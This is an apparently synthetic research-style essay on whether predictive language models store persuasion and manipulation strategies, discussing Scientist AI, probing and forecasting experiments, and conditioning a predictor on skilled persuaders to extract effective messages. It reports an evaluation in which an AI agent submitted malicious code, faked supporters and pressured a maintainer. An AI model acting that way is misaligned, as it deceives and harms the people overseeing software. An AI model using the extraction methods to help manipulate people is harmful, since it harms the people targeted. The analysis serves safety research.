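# Persuasion and manipulation strategies stored in predictive models, and whether they can be extracted or withheld

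## Predictors, queries and extractable strategies

Predictive models learn from records of what people have written, said and done. Large language models, the best-known kind, learn from text, and a fair amount of that text was meant to influence people, such as sales calls, campaign leaflets, fundraising letters, arguments over rent and scam emails. A model that predicts such material well may have learned what makes people agree, pay or change their minds. Anyone who can query the model might then extract that knowledge and use it on somebody. This can happen even if the model has no goals, because the person querying it supplies one.

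How serious the possibility is depends on what such models have learned, what a user can get them to produce, and whether the resulting strategies work when someone tries them. A few terms help to distinguish these questions.

### A sales call as a prediction problem

A predictor is a model trained only to give probabilities, based on some context, for what is true or for what text or event comes next. For example, the context might be the transcript of a sales call in which the seller has described a home alarm system and named a price, and the customer has replied that she needs to think about it. With invented numbers, the predictor might give a 40 percent chance that the seller next asks what is holding her back, 25 percent that he offers a discount, 20 percent that he offers to call again next week, and the rest to everything else. The output describes what sellers tend to do at that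 point in a call.

Conditioning means fixing part of the context so that the predictor makes predictions for cases where that context holds. If a line at the top of the transcript states that this seller has the best record in the company, the probabilities shift towards whatever such sellers do. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen texts such as the calls of one successful seller, has a similar effect that lasts beyond a single query. A user can also fix the seller's next line and ask for the probability that the customer buys before the call ends.

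A predictor's world model is the part of its learned knowledge that represents how the world, including people, produces the data. The customer's reply may mean that the price is too high, that she shares the decision with someone else, or that she wants to get off the phone. A predictor that represents these possibilities separately has more information to predict from than one that has learned only which sentences tend to follow which.

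A strategy query is a question whose answer gives the asker something to say or do to change another person's belief or action. An example is asking what the company's best salesperson would say next to a hesitant customer. Asking whether it will rain tomorrow is normally not a strategy query. Many questions fall in between, such as asking for the customer's most likely reason for hesitating. The answer is a fact about her, but the salesperson can also use it to decide which concern to target.

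Developers build commercial chatbots by starting with a pure predictor, a language model that matches the distribution of human text, and training it further on instructions and human ratings, after which it is no longer a pure predictor. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that goal-directed behaviour usually comes from this second stage. They add that even the untuned model can serve someone's goals if a little software writes those goals into the input at each turn of a dialogue. The output is then a sample of what a human with those goals would presumably have written.

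### The Scientist AI proposal

The same authors propose a system called Scientist AI that would stay a predictor. They worry about agents, AI systems that pursue goals and may deceive or manipulate people along the way. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, describe a recent case from an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent submitted malicious code to a real public software project, created fake online identities to make the change seem independently supported, and kept pressing the human maintainer to accept it after the harmful code had come to light. The manipulation came from the system itself as it pursued an assigned task, and Scientist AI is meant to remove that source of manipulation.

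The 2025 version has two parts. A world model generates theories, which are causal explanations of the observed data in natural or formal language. An inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, with no memory of earlier queries. Each theory T carries a weight proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data if the theory were true. The prior favours short theories: every extra bit of description halves it, so ten extra bits cost a factor of 1,024. The answer to a query is the average over theories:

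P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data), summed over all T.

In the sales call example, suppose only two theories of the hesitation remain: the price (weight 0.7) and a partner who has to agree (weight 0.3). If a discount would close the sale with probability 0.4 when the price is the obstacle and 0.05 when the partner is, the machine predicts that a discount would close the sale with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 29.5 percent. Nobody can compute this sum exactly for a realistic number of theories, so a neural network approximates it.

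This design separates the world model from the inference machine. An ordinary language model has no such division, since training fits a single network directly to word sequences. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the division with the board game Go, whose rules fit on one page of code while strong play takes a large neural network. Persuasion is plausibly similar, in that even with a compact account of how people make decisions, finding the best thing to say in a given call takes further computation. The inference machine is built for that kind of computation, and it is the part a user would query.

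Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rebuild the design around a single Predictor. It works on a vast set of statements in natural language, mathematics or code, each of them true or false. A claim that it rains in Montreal on a given day in 2030 qualifies. A greeting does not, though the statement that a certain person uttered the greeting does. The Predictor, written Q, takes a context x and a statement y and returns a number Q(y | x). Its target is a Bayesian posterior,

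Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

the probability that follows from a broad prior P₀ over causal models after correct updating on a fixed dataset Dₙ of n records. The training penalty reaches zero only at that target. A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that may bear on a query. Q assigns probabilities to them, and the system can average over several such sets of statements to improve its answer.

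Bengio and colleagues specify this design in the 2026 paper but do not report training a Predictor. They state what the conversion of raw text into usable records must achieve, but not how to do it. Experiments on extraction therefore have to use ordinary language models, most of which have already gone through the second stage of training.

### Who said it, and whether it is true

The conversion of raw text is the part of the design most relevant to sales talk and propaganda. It sorts every record into factual statements and communication acts. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven results become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that someone said something, with the source, place and date, but not whether it is true. The 2026 paper's example is a claim from the Flat Earth Society's website that the Earth constantly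 accelerates upwards. It is recorded as fact that the society made the claim, but the claim itself remains a hypothesis that is very improbable given the rest of the data. Lu and Bengio apply the rule to a company that declares its product safe, and they note that human text contains attempts at persuasion as well as facts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a lay account from the nonprofit behind the design, extends the same treatment to claims that nobody can settle yet, such as a forecast of global temperature in 2035.

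Suppose the alarm seller tells the customer that the offer ends on Friday. The dataset records that he told her so. Whether the offer really ends on Friday is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity to which the Predictor must assign a probability, and the design requires the Explainer to include it among the possible explanations of the remark. The seller's intentions are another possible explanation. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper names an author's intentions as the kind of cause the system should discover for itself. The 2026 paper classes intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so one can only infer how probable they are.

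When asked whether the offer ends on Friday, an ordinary text predictor instead gives probabilities for what someone in that conversation would say, and a seller would say yes. Telling it to make only true statements does not fix this. As Bengio and colleagues point out, some people given that instruction lie or make mistakes anyway, and a model of human text reproduces the pattern.

The sorting labels persuasive material in the training data but does not delete it. The resulting records show who told what to whom and include what the listener later said and did, so they are, if anything, a better organized source on persuasion than raw text. Bengio and colleagues argue that the conversion removes no information, and that a Predictor close to its target could in principle reproduce ordinary next-word probabilities. For a given opening of a text, a user would define a statement for each possible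 next word, true if the text continues with that word, and query the probability of each. They treat this as an engineering requirement and have not tested whether current training methods meet it. If they do, a user could repeat these queries to generate a sales pitch word by word, even from a Scientist AI that returns only probabilities.

### Forecasting an effect without a stake in it

The other half of the design is a training condition called consequence-invariance, which says that nothing in the training process may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the effects that its answers have, or would have, after release. Current chatbots don't meet this condition. Human raters score their outputs and training reinforces whatever scored well, so an answer's effect on a person feeds back into the model.

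The condition still allows developers to train the Predictor to forecast the effects of an action, including the release of its own answers. Bengio's Predictor is supposed to resemble an analyst on a fixed salary who estimates which of two pitches will sell more alarms. Unlike a seller on commission, her pay does not depend on the sales.

The most important claim for persuasion, which follows from these pieces, is that an honest Predictor can model people's planning and deception without practising either. Here, "honest" means that its answers are calibrated (about 30 percent of the statements given a 30 percent probability turn out true), fair, and not chosen to influence what happens next. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is poor.

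This claim rests partly on proof and partly on conjecture. The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor by the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and the factor by which training can raise that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because the harms they consider require the Predictor to underestimate danger repeatedly, in a coherent pattern across many queries, and few possible error patterns do this. They concede that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

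Even if the argument succeeds completely, it gives no protection against a person who asks an honest Predictor how to deceive somebody, because the Predictor can help without making any error. Accurate answers help a swindler, and they become more useful as the Predictor improves. The authors exclude this case from their guarantee, listing as out of scope "misuse by humans who intentionally deploy an honest SAI Predictor in harmful ways". For this reason, they do not want the bare Predictor released, and would place a guardrail in front of it that withholds any answer whose estimated harm is too high.

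The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues had already described this misuse, including persuasive narratives for mass manipulation, propaganda tailored to sway elections, and models of voter behaviour that help someone suppress an opposition. It also describes a user who repeatedly asks what to do to reach a goal, carries out the answers and reports the results, which turns the predictor into the core of an agent. The first step of that loop is a single strategy query, which may be all a manipulator needs. The study of extraction starts from this excluded case, in which a possibly dishonest person queries an honest model.

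### Persuasion, manipulation, fraud and negotiation

Persuasion is changing a person's beliefs or actions through communication, honest or not. A doctor who talks a patient into taking his tablets is persuading him, and so is a con artist who talks someone out of their savings. The 2025 paper uses the word more narrowly, for a strong influence that may change people's minds even against their own interests. The broader sense is more useful here because most experiments measure whether people's beliefs or actions changed, and only some examine how the change was brought about.

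Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons. The boundary between manipulation and legitimate persuasion is blurred. A true remark can manipulate if the speaker chose it because the listener was frightened or exhausted, and an appeal to emotion may be a fair reason when the emotion fits the facts. Two researchers counting manipulative messages may well draw the line in different places.

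Deception is easier to define. Lu and Bengio describe it as a false impression about one's identity, intentions or actions that serves to influence another party in pursuit of a goal. Because this description requires a goal, a Predictor without goals cannot deceive, whatever it outputs. People can still use its outputs to deceive others. If someone asks which false story a certain customer would believe, the correct reply is a true statement about a false story, and the caller can then deceive the customer by telling them that story.

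Fraud, in the ordinary sense, is deliberate deception that gets money, property or access from a victim. It is a form of manipulation, and its material result makes success easier to observe than a change of opinion. In a negotiation, parties with partly opposed interests look for terms that each will accept. They usually mix reasons with pressure and some bluffing, and much of the skill is in guessing the other side's limits. A query for the lowest price a particular landlord would accept is therefore a strategy query, even though its answer is a single number.

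### When a strategy counts as extractable

A strategy is extractable if a user can obtain it with a feasible number of queries and it works on real people. This is a working definition, and neither Scientist AI paper gives one.

Each test prevents a different mistake. Language models readily produce confident, fluent sales advice, but it may have no effect on customers, so obtaining it proves little. A model might also contain what is needed for a highly effective message that nobody can find without comparing ten million candidates. Feasibility depends on who is asking. A political campaign with a budget could easily run ten thousand automated queries, while someone typing by hand could not realistically do so. Refusals also fall under the first test. If a model refuses every request for a strategy, the strategy is not extractable until somebody finds a way around the refusal.

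A message's effectiveness has to be measured against an alternative. For example, a message may work better than no message but worse than an experienced canvasser. Persuasion uplift is the change in a persuasion outcome due to using the model, compared with a stated alternative such as no message or a human persuader.

A list of known sales techniques is the easiest case, since it takes one query to extract. Some of the techniques presumably work when experienced people use them, so the list may well pass both tests if the definition is read literally. But it is poor evidence that a model stores anything dangerous, because sales manuals contained the same techniques before any language model existed, and the uplift over a manual is probably close to nothing.

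A message written for one named person is harder to judge. Producing the first draft again takes one query, plus the effort of collecting facts about her and putting them in the context. If the context holds only a name and the training data contain nothing else about her, even a perfect Bayesian answer can only draw on what persuades people like her. A single trial also cannot settle the second test, because whether or not she buys, nobody learns what she would have done after a standard letter. The evidence has to come from many recipients, randomly assigned tailored or generic messages. Such evidence supports a claim about the method of tailoring, and about her case only on average.

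The third case is a forecast of how that same person will react to a given message. A single forecast is a probability and contains no instructions. It becomes part of a strategy when the asker compares forecasts for different messages, so the number of queries grows with the number of messages compared. Passing the second test then requires more than calibration. Suppose one customer in five buys an alarm. A predictor that returns 20 percent for every customer and every message is perfectly calibrated across the whole group but useless for choosing what to say. The asker needs forecasts that change with the message, in the right direction for this particular customer, and a model can have a decent overall forecasting score without providing them.

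## Why predicting persuasive text requires knowing what persuades

Developers do not set out to build language models whose forecasts of a customer's reaction change with the seller's message. The reason to expect such forecasts anyway is that they lower prediction error. The argument has three premises:

1. Human data records attempts to persuade together with people's reactions.
2. Predicting those reactions well requires representing how they depend on the tactic and the person.
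3. That dependence is what a strategy query asks for.

If all three premises are true, a model that learns to predict enough human text will store knowledge of what persuades, even if no one intended it. Each premise is partly true, and the evidence is much better for average reactions than for a particular person's.

### What a tactic is worth in bits

Suppose the sellers at the alarm company end their calls in one of two ways and toss a coin to choose. Suppose also that customers say yes to the first closing 30 percent of the time and to the second 10 percent. A predictor that ignores the closing can do no better than forecast a 20 percent chance of a yes on every call.

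Log loss, the standard penalty for such forecasts, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty comes in bits. For the predictor that ignores the closing, the expected penalty per call is

−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.722 bits.

A predictor that takes the closing into account forecasts 30 percent for calls with the first closing and 10 percent for calls with the second. The same formula gives 0.881 bits and 0.469 bits respectively, an average of 0.675. Using the closing therefore saves 0.047 bits per call.

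The general result takes only a few lines. Write T for the tactic, R for the reply and q for any forecast that ignores the tactic. The expected log loss of q is

−Σ P(r) log₂ q(r) = H(R) + D(P ‖ q), summed over all replies r.

H(R), the entropy of the reply, is the loss of a forecaster who gives the true overall frequencies. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from those frequencies. It is never negative, so no forecast that ignores the tactic can have an expected loss below H(R). The same reasoning, applied to each tactic separately, gives the lowest loss for a forecast that uses the tactic. This is H(R | T), the average over tactics of the entropy that remains for someone who knows the tactic. The most a predictor can gain is the difference,

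H(R) − H(R | T) = Σ P(t, r) log₂ [P(r | t) / P(r)] = I(T; R),

which is the definition of the mutual information between tactic and reply. It is zero only when replies have the same distribution under every tactic. It is also what an ideal predictor would lose if someone removed the knowledge and left everything else in place.

The person enters in the same way. If C stands for what the context reveals about the customer, the gain from using both is

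I(T, C; R) = I(C; R) + I(T; R | C).

The last term can be positive even when the tactic appears to make no difference by itself. Suppose half the customers live alone and respond to the two closings at 30 and 10 percent, as before, while the other half share a home and respond at 10 and 30 percent. Each closing now succeeds 20 percent of the time overall, and each group says yes 20 percent of the time. Knowing only the closing or only the group does not improve the forecast, but knowing both saves 0.047 bits. A predictor has to learn combinations like this before it can tailor a message to a person, and they are harder to find because neither factor is predictive by itself.

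If a thousand-word call transcript takes 3 bits per word to predict, saving 0.047 bits reduces the total by only about one part in 64,000, but the saving recurs on every call. Under Scientist AI's prior, which favours short theories, a rule about closings that takes ten bits to write down makes up for its length after about 214 calls on average. Ordinary training doesn't weigh a rule's length against its benefit this exactly, and a small network may use its limited capacity for more common regularities.

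### Missing and one-sided records

Much persuasive text survives without a record of how people reacted to it. A campaign leaflet doesn't show how its readers voted, and a scam email posted on a warning page seldom includes the victim's reply. People also often choose to publish examples that worked, such as the model conversations in a sales manual or a reprinted fundraising letter that raised a lot of money.

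Selection of this kind can completely remove the incentive in the example. If the alarm company releases only calls that ended in a sale, the reply is always yes, so the closing doesn't help predict it. Three quarters of the released calls contain the first closing, which is a clue that it persuades better, but only for someone who knows that sellers used both closings equally often. Otherwise, sellers may have used the first closing more often.

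Persuasion researchers face the same shortage of failed attempts. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, used two sets of persuasive dialogues in which most attempts succeeded, so they had GPT-4.1 write more failures to balance them. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used headline tests from the news site Upworthy, which had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. The site published only the winning headlines, so a model trained on its pages alone would have seen no losing ones to compare them with.

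Some records include both the attempt to persuade and its result. The public archive of Upworthy's headline tests from 2013 to 2015 lists, in 128,217 rows, how many times each headline was shown and how many clicks it got. PersuasionforGood, one of the dialogue collections, contains conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity, along with the other person's decision. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, which run from 1674 to 1913 and contain testimony, examinations and verdicts. So the first premise holds for some kinds of persuasion and fails for others. It is probably weaker for fraud, since victims rarely publish their half of the correspondence.

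### How far word patterns go

The mutual-information identity sets a limit on the loss but does not determine how a predictor reaches it. A table that links each closing phrase to its success rate would save the full 0.047 bits without representing anything about customers. One objection to the second premise is therefore that word-level patterns may be enough for prediction.

Jung and An used the headline tests to compare various predictors directly. They took 2,892 pairs of headlines for the same article, all from after September 2014 and with a clear difference in click rate, and counted how often each predictor picked the winner. Guessing would be right half the time. Qwen3 is a family of openly available language models, here with 8 billion or 0.6 billion parameters, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a commercial model from Anthropic.

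| Predictor | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, prompted as a reader | 53.7% |
| Classifier using only words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned on earlier click records | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned on earlier click records | 86.5% |

The word classifier beats guessing by a little over half as much as the best model does. The remaining 17 points require something that word counts miss, such as word order or meaning, but not necessarily a representation of readers. The records don't include who clicked. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's good result also suggests that a fairly simple representation is enough for this task. The task covers one publisher and leaves out close contests.

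The larger model already contained some of the relevant information before it was trained on click data. Jung and An trained a probe, which is a small classifier, on the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) without changing the model itself. The probe recovered part of the fine-tuned model's lead over a classifier based on general-purpose sentence representations. If a probe can recover a property, the network represents that property in an accessible form, though it may not use it.

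Jaipersaud and colleagues trained linear probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to identify whether the persuasion in a conversation succeeded, the target's personality on the five standard traits, and whether the persuader appealed to logic, emotion or credibility. GPT-4o generated all the training conversations, roughly 100 per class. They tested the probes on PersuasionforGood and on DailyPersuasion, a collection of dialogues between GPT-powered agents.

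In DailyPersuasion, the probe separated successes from failures perfectly at the second-to-last turn. In the human conversations, which average 20 turns, it did best at turns 8, 10 and 12. The target usually announces a decision at these points, so the probe mainly detects a reaction that is already in the text. In one failed attempt, its estimate of success fell sharply when the target refused, then rose again when the two people exchanged friendly goodbyes. Detecting a reaction is a much weaker ability than the second premise requires, which is forecasting the reaction before it happens.

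The strategy probe matched the labels of a stronger model, GPT-4.1 Nano, more closely than the Llama model did when prompted. But those labels are uncertain. GPT-4 and a human annotator had an agreement score of only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. No method was best on every personality trait.

Early in the conversation, at turns 3 to 5, low agreeableness or high neuroticism scores picked out a large share of the failed attempts with few false alarms. But in the failed conversation that Jaipersaud and colleagues examine closely, the target was already refusing by then, and GPT-4.1 made up some of the other failed conversations. They also found that extraversion scores rose with emotional appeals in both collections. This links a tactic to a kind of person but not to success, and they advise caution because extraversion is hard to judge from text.

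### Average reactions and particular people

Survey experiments give a cleaner test, because researchers assign the messages at random and record every answer. For their 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered experiments on representative samples of Americans. They gave GPT-4 the material from each experiment, had it simulate how such samples would answer, and took the difference between the simulated groups as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

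The published version of *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It reports that the correlations stayed high for studies not published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of the results cannot explain the performance. Prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also did well.

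GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study. The German newspaper taz, in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, notes that human forecasters exaggerate in the same way. A high correlation is still possible because correlation ignores scale. For example, forecasts of 2, 4 and 8 points correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 4 points. The error matters for log loss, which depends on accurate probabilities, but much less to someone who only wants to know which of several messages works best.

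Other tests support the result for average reactions. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, those of 119 human experts at 0.87, and those of the older GPT-3.5 at only 0.07. This was a single study, but the gap between the two models suggests the ability grew with general capability. Training on past experiments improves predictions further. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which brought its predictions for entirely new studies 36 percent closer to the distribution of human answers.

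Predictions get worse outside surveys. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations on 15 very large studies with 606 effects, though pooled expert forecasts did no better. Chen and colleagues had a model choose among possible outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics, where people act in ordinary settings. *The AI interviewer* gives its accuracy as about 78 percent. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes the accuracy as very uneven, with worse results for studies on gender and for non-Western settings.

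The weakest results concern differences between people, the part of the second premise that matters most for tailoring. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that GPT-4's predictions in Hewitt's study correlated poorly with demographic interaction effects, which are differences between groups in how strongly a message moves them. The example of customers who live alone or share a home is one such effect. *The AI interviewer* describes a similar gap in 154 psychology experiments that Cui and colleagues repeated with GPT-4 in place of human subjects. The model reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions.

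Individuals are even harder to predict. Researchers at the Hebrew University and Hadassah Medical School had GPT-4 estimate the average answers of 600 people to two personality questionnaires before anyone had filled them in. TechRadar reports in *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* that the estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.71 and 0.85, but the researchers warn that this does not show that the questionnaires measure individual differences. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) describes a study which found that digital twins, models set up to answer as specific people would, do not yet reproduce those people's views.

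A record of a person's past behaviour can help a model a lot in predicting what they will do. In a separate test, Jung and An asked models which news article a particular reader had clicked. Guessing would be right 21.8 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 28.7 percent of the time without the reader's history and 38.1 percent with it. A model fine-tuned on clicks improved by a similar amount, from 31.0 to 40.2 percent. The information needed to predict one person may therefore come mostly from the context the user supplies, and the model's stored knowledge may determine how well it can use that context.

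### Persuading without working out the listener

A persuader may not need a detailed understanding of the listener. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of what others know, believe and want. Planning theory of mind, as they use the term, means working out which change to someone's beliefs would lead to the desired choice, then bringing that change about.

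In each game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. In one example, the proposals affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects of the three proposals, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target initially prefers proposal C, and the persuader wants it to choose A. Learning two of the four missing facts would lead the target to prefer A, but learning all four would lead it to choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal the right facts and withhold the others.

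The persuader sees what the target knows and values in the "revealed" version, but has to ask in the "hidden" version. The first target was a bot with fixed values. It answered truthfully, never volunteered information, and switched only when the disclosed facts made another proposal better by those values. Later targets were people, first with assigned values and then with their own. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal, for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and for human persuaders.

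| Target | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the bot knew and wanted, it did no better than random disclosure, which would succeed in at most about 10 percent of games. Human persuaders asked an average of 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts in those games. o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts, and disclosing too much leads the bot to the wrong proposal. Against people, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders in both versions, though its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed one.

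The transcripts suggest that o3 succeeded without planning its arguments around the listener. When the targets were people with assigned values, it asked only 0.4 questions per hidden game and still won half of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that the bot, given the same facts, would have agreed in only 2 percent of those games. They suggest that o3 may rely on a large volume of information and on familiar arguments about the topic.

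Some of the difference comes from the targets rather than from rhetoric. People volunteered what they cared about. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, while people may have been willing to go along with the persuader. People's choices were almost never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and were better in 19 percent of games. The samples are small. The 94 percent comes from 18 games, after the researchers excluded more than half of all trials, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the values in the survey. The failure against the bot could also reflect trouble with long plans or with an uncooperative partner.

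These results bear on the second premise by distinguishing knowledge of persuasive tactics from knowledge of the listener. A model can learn that detailed, fact-heavy arguments tend to persuade people, and can persuade effectively, without representing what a particular listener believes. When given the listener's values, as in the revealed games, it can use them very well. The experiment does not show what newer models or a pure predictor would do, because it tested o3, a chatbot from April 2025 that OpenAI trained further to reason.

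### Simulated listeners

Most studies of persuasion measure a belief only before and after a conversation, so they don't show how it changed during the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 at the start, after each message from GPT-5, and at the end. One claim was that social media is making people stupid. GPT-5 argued for the claim if the person's first rating was 50 or below, and against it otherwise.

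The ratings fell into two patterns. Among 44 people, beliefs hardly moved, with an average final shift of 0.039 in the study's normalised units. Among the other 40, the average shift was 0.437. Most of that change came early, and part of it then faded. Messages that relied more on authority were associated with smaller shifts, both in 32 of the new conversations and in 750 from an earlier debate experiment. This evidence is modest, since the result from the 32 conversations only just reached statistical significance and the persuasion styles were not randomly assigned.

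Data of this kind can show whether a language model playing the listener changes its mind as people do. An ordinary prompted model scored 64.7 out of 100 for human-likeness, while real participants scored 80.0. Moore and colleagues then built a simulated listener around a Bayesian network, which links a claim to a few supporting beliefs and gives each a probability. A language model splits each message into separate arguments, the network updates the probabilities, and a language model uses the result to write a reply. This listener scored 81.3. Describing the network in the ordinary model's prompt did not help, and that model scored 64.2. Another language model, GPT-5.4, assigned all these scores, so they measure how human the conversations look, not how accurately a simulator predicts a given person.

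The ordinary model was also too easy to convince. A deliberately naive persuader moved it 0.076 in the intended direction but moved the network-based listener 0.069 the other way. Jung and An cite a related finding that simulated sales customers voiced only half as much resistance as real people who did not buy. The second stage of training, which tends to produce agreeable chatbots, may be part of the problem. If so, a pure predictor might simulate a reluctant customer better, but these studies did not test one.

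Cheng and colleagues approached the problem from theory. They turned Old Bailey trials into games in which a prosecutor reveals evidence in stages and a simulated court updates its belief in the defendant's guilt. They then prompted models to follow different rules for updating. One of them, Grether's model, changes Bayes' rule by adding two exponents:

P(guilty | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | guilty)^β × P(guilty)^α.

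When both exponents are 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. A person with β below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and a person with α below 1 gives too little weight to prior belief. Suppose the court starts at 50 percent and hears evidence that is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty. A Bayesian court moves to 75 percent, but one with β at 0.5 moves only to 63 percent.

Large models could approximately follow such rules when prompted, while small ones often failed. Additional training reduced the small models' error by 26.5 percent on rule settings that were not in the training data. Without instructions, the large models stayed fairly close to Bayesian updating, though real people often depart from it. The experiment shows that a large model can work out how a listener would react under a given theory of that listener. The only human participants checked the labels on the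 evidence, so the experiment does not show whether the model can tell which theory fits a real person.

### Forecasts without a stated rule

Even a model that predicts reactions well may answer poorly when asked what works. In the headline tests, Qwen3 8B did little better than guessing when prompted, but far better after training on click records. Question marks account for part of the failure. Headlines with a question mark tended to lose in the real tests (correlation −0.174), but the prompted model preferred them. After one form of training on the clicks, its choices had a correlation of −0.165, close to the real figure. When prompted, Claude Opus 5.5 disfavored question marks, but less than half as strongly as the clicks warranted.

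Jung and An attribute this to the difference between what people say they like and what they do. Text contains many statements about what people like, and a prompted model may reproduce them. The improvement shows that asking a model a single question can give a misleading picture of what the same network can predict. It does not prove that the model already contained the right answers, since the click records also gave it new information about Upworthy's readers.

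A language model can be just as unreliable when it predicts how its own simulated subjects will behave. *Automated Social Science* (2024) describes a system in which language models design social experiments and play the subjects. When the researchers described the experiments and asked the model to predict the results, its estimates of how strongly one factor affects another were on average 13.2 times as large as the effects in the simulations.

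The third premise does not require a model to explain what persuades, because a seller who gets bad general advice from the model can still compare its forecasts for several messages.

A more serious problem is that those forecasts may reflect correlation rather than causation. Suppose neither of the alarm company's closings has any effect, and eager customers buy 35 percent of the time and reluctant ones 5 percent, whatever the seller says. Sellers now choose a closing by how eager the customer sounds, instead of by coin toss. They use the first closing with five eager customers for every reluctant one, and the second with five reluctant customers for every eager one. The success rates in the records are then the same as before, 30 percent for the first closing and 10 percent for the second.

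A predictor given only the closing and the reply still saves 0.047 bits by using the closing, and its forecasts are perfectly calibrated on calls like those in the records. But a seller who uses the first closing with every customer will sell nothing extra. The predictor estimates how often customers say yes when sellers choose a given closing, while the strategy query is about how often they would say yes if the seller used it regardless of who was on the line. These two rates are the same in the coin-toss version but differ here.

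A predictor that can distinguish eager customers from reluctant ones by what they said earlier in the call will correctly estimate that the closing adds nothing. Randomised records also help separate the effect of the wording from the audience's existing inclination, which is one reason headline tests and survey experiments are such useful training data. Ordinary sales calls are less reliable because good sellers choose their words to suit the customer, often in response to a tone of voice that the transcript leaves out.

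## Conditioning a predictor on a skilled persuader

The simplest way to get persuasive text from a predictor is to make the context look like the work of a skilled persuader. Good and bad persuaders write differently, so clues about the author, such as a job title, the place of publication or the quality of the text so far, change what the predictor is likely to produce next.

### A mixture over skill levels

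Let x be the context, y a possible continuation and s the speaker's skill. The context does not state s, so an ideal predictor averages over it:

P(y | x) = Σ P(s | x) × P(y | x, s), summed over all skill levels s.

The first factor is the probability of each skill level given the context. The second is the probability that a speaker at that skill level would continue with y. The formula has the same form as Scientist AI's average over theories, with the speaker's skill in place of the theory. Changing the context shifts probability from one kind of speaker to another, and the model doesn't have to learn anything new.

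Suppose experts write 5 percent of campaign messages. An expert's message shifts readers' opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale, and anyone else's shifts them by 4. If the context gives no clue about the author, messages sampled from the predictor shift opinions by an average of 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.2 points. If the context raises the probability of an expert author to 60 percent, the average becomes 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 points.

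Raising the probability that the writer is an expert from 5 to 60 percent takes strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, the context has to be 28.5 times as likely to come from an expert as from another writer. The byline of a well-known consultancy would be enough if 57 percent of experts' messages carried one and only 2 percent of other writers' messages did. If 10 percent of other writers' messages carried one, the byline would raise the probability of an expert only to 23 percent, and the average shift to 4.9 points.

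Samples vary around this average. When the probability of an expert writer is 60 percent, four messages in ten are still what an ordinary writer would produce. The predictor also conditions the rest of each message on its opening sentences. If experts write a particular opening half as often as other people do, that opening lowers the probability of an expert from 60 to 43 percent, and the remaining sentences get worse on average.

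All this assumes that the predictor can write as an expert would. A small network might recognise an expert's byline but lack the knowledge to write the message an expert would, and no context can make up for that.

### Player skill in a chess model

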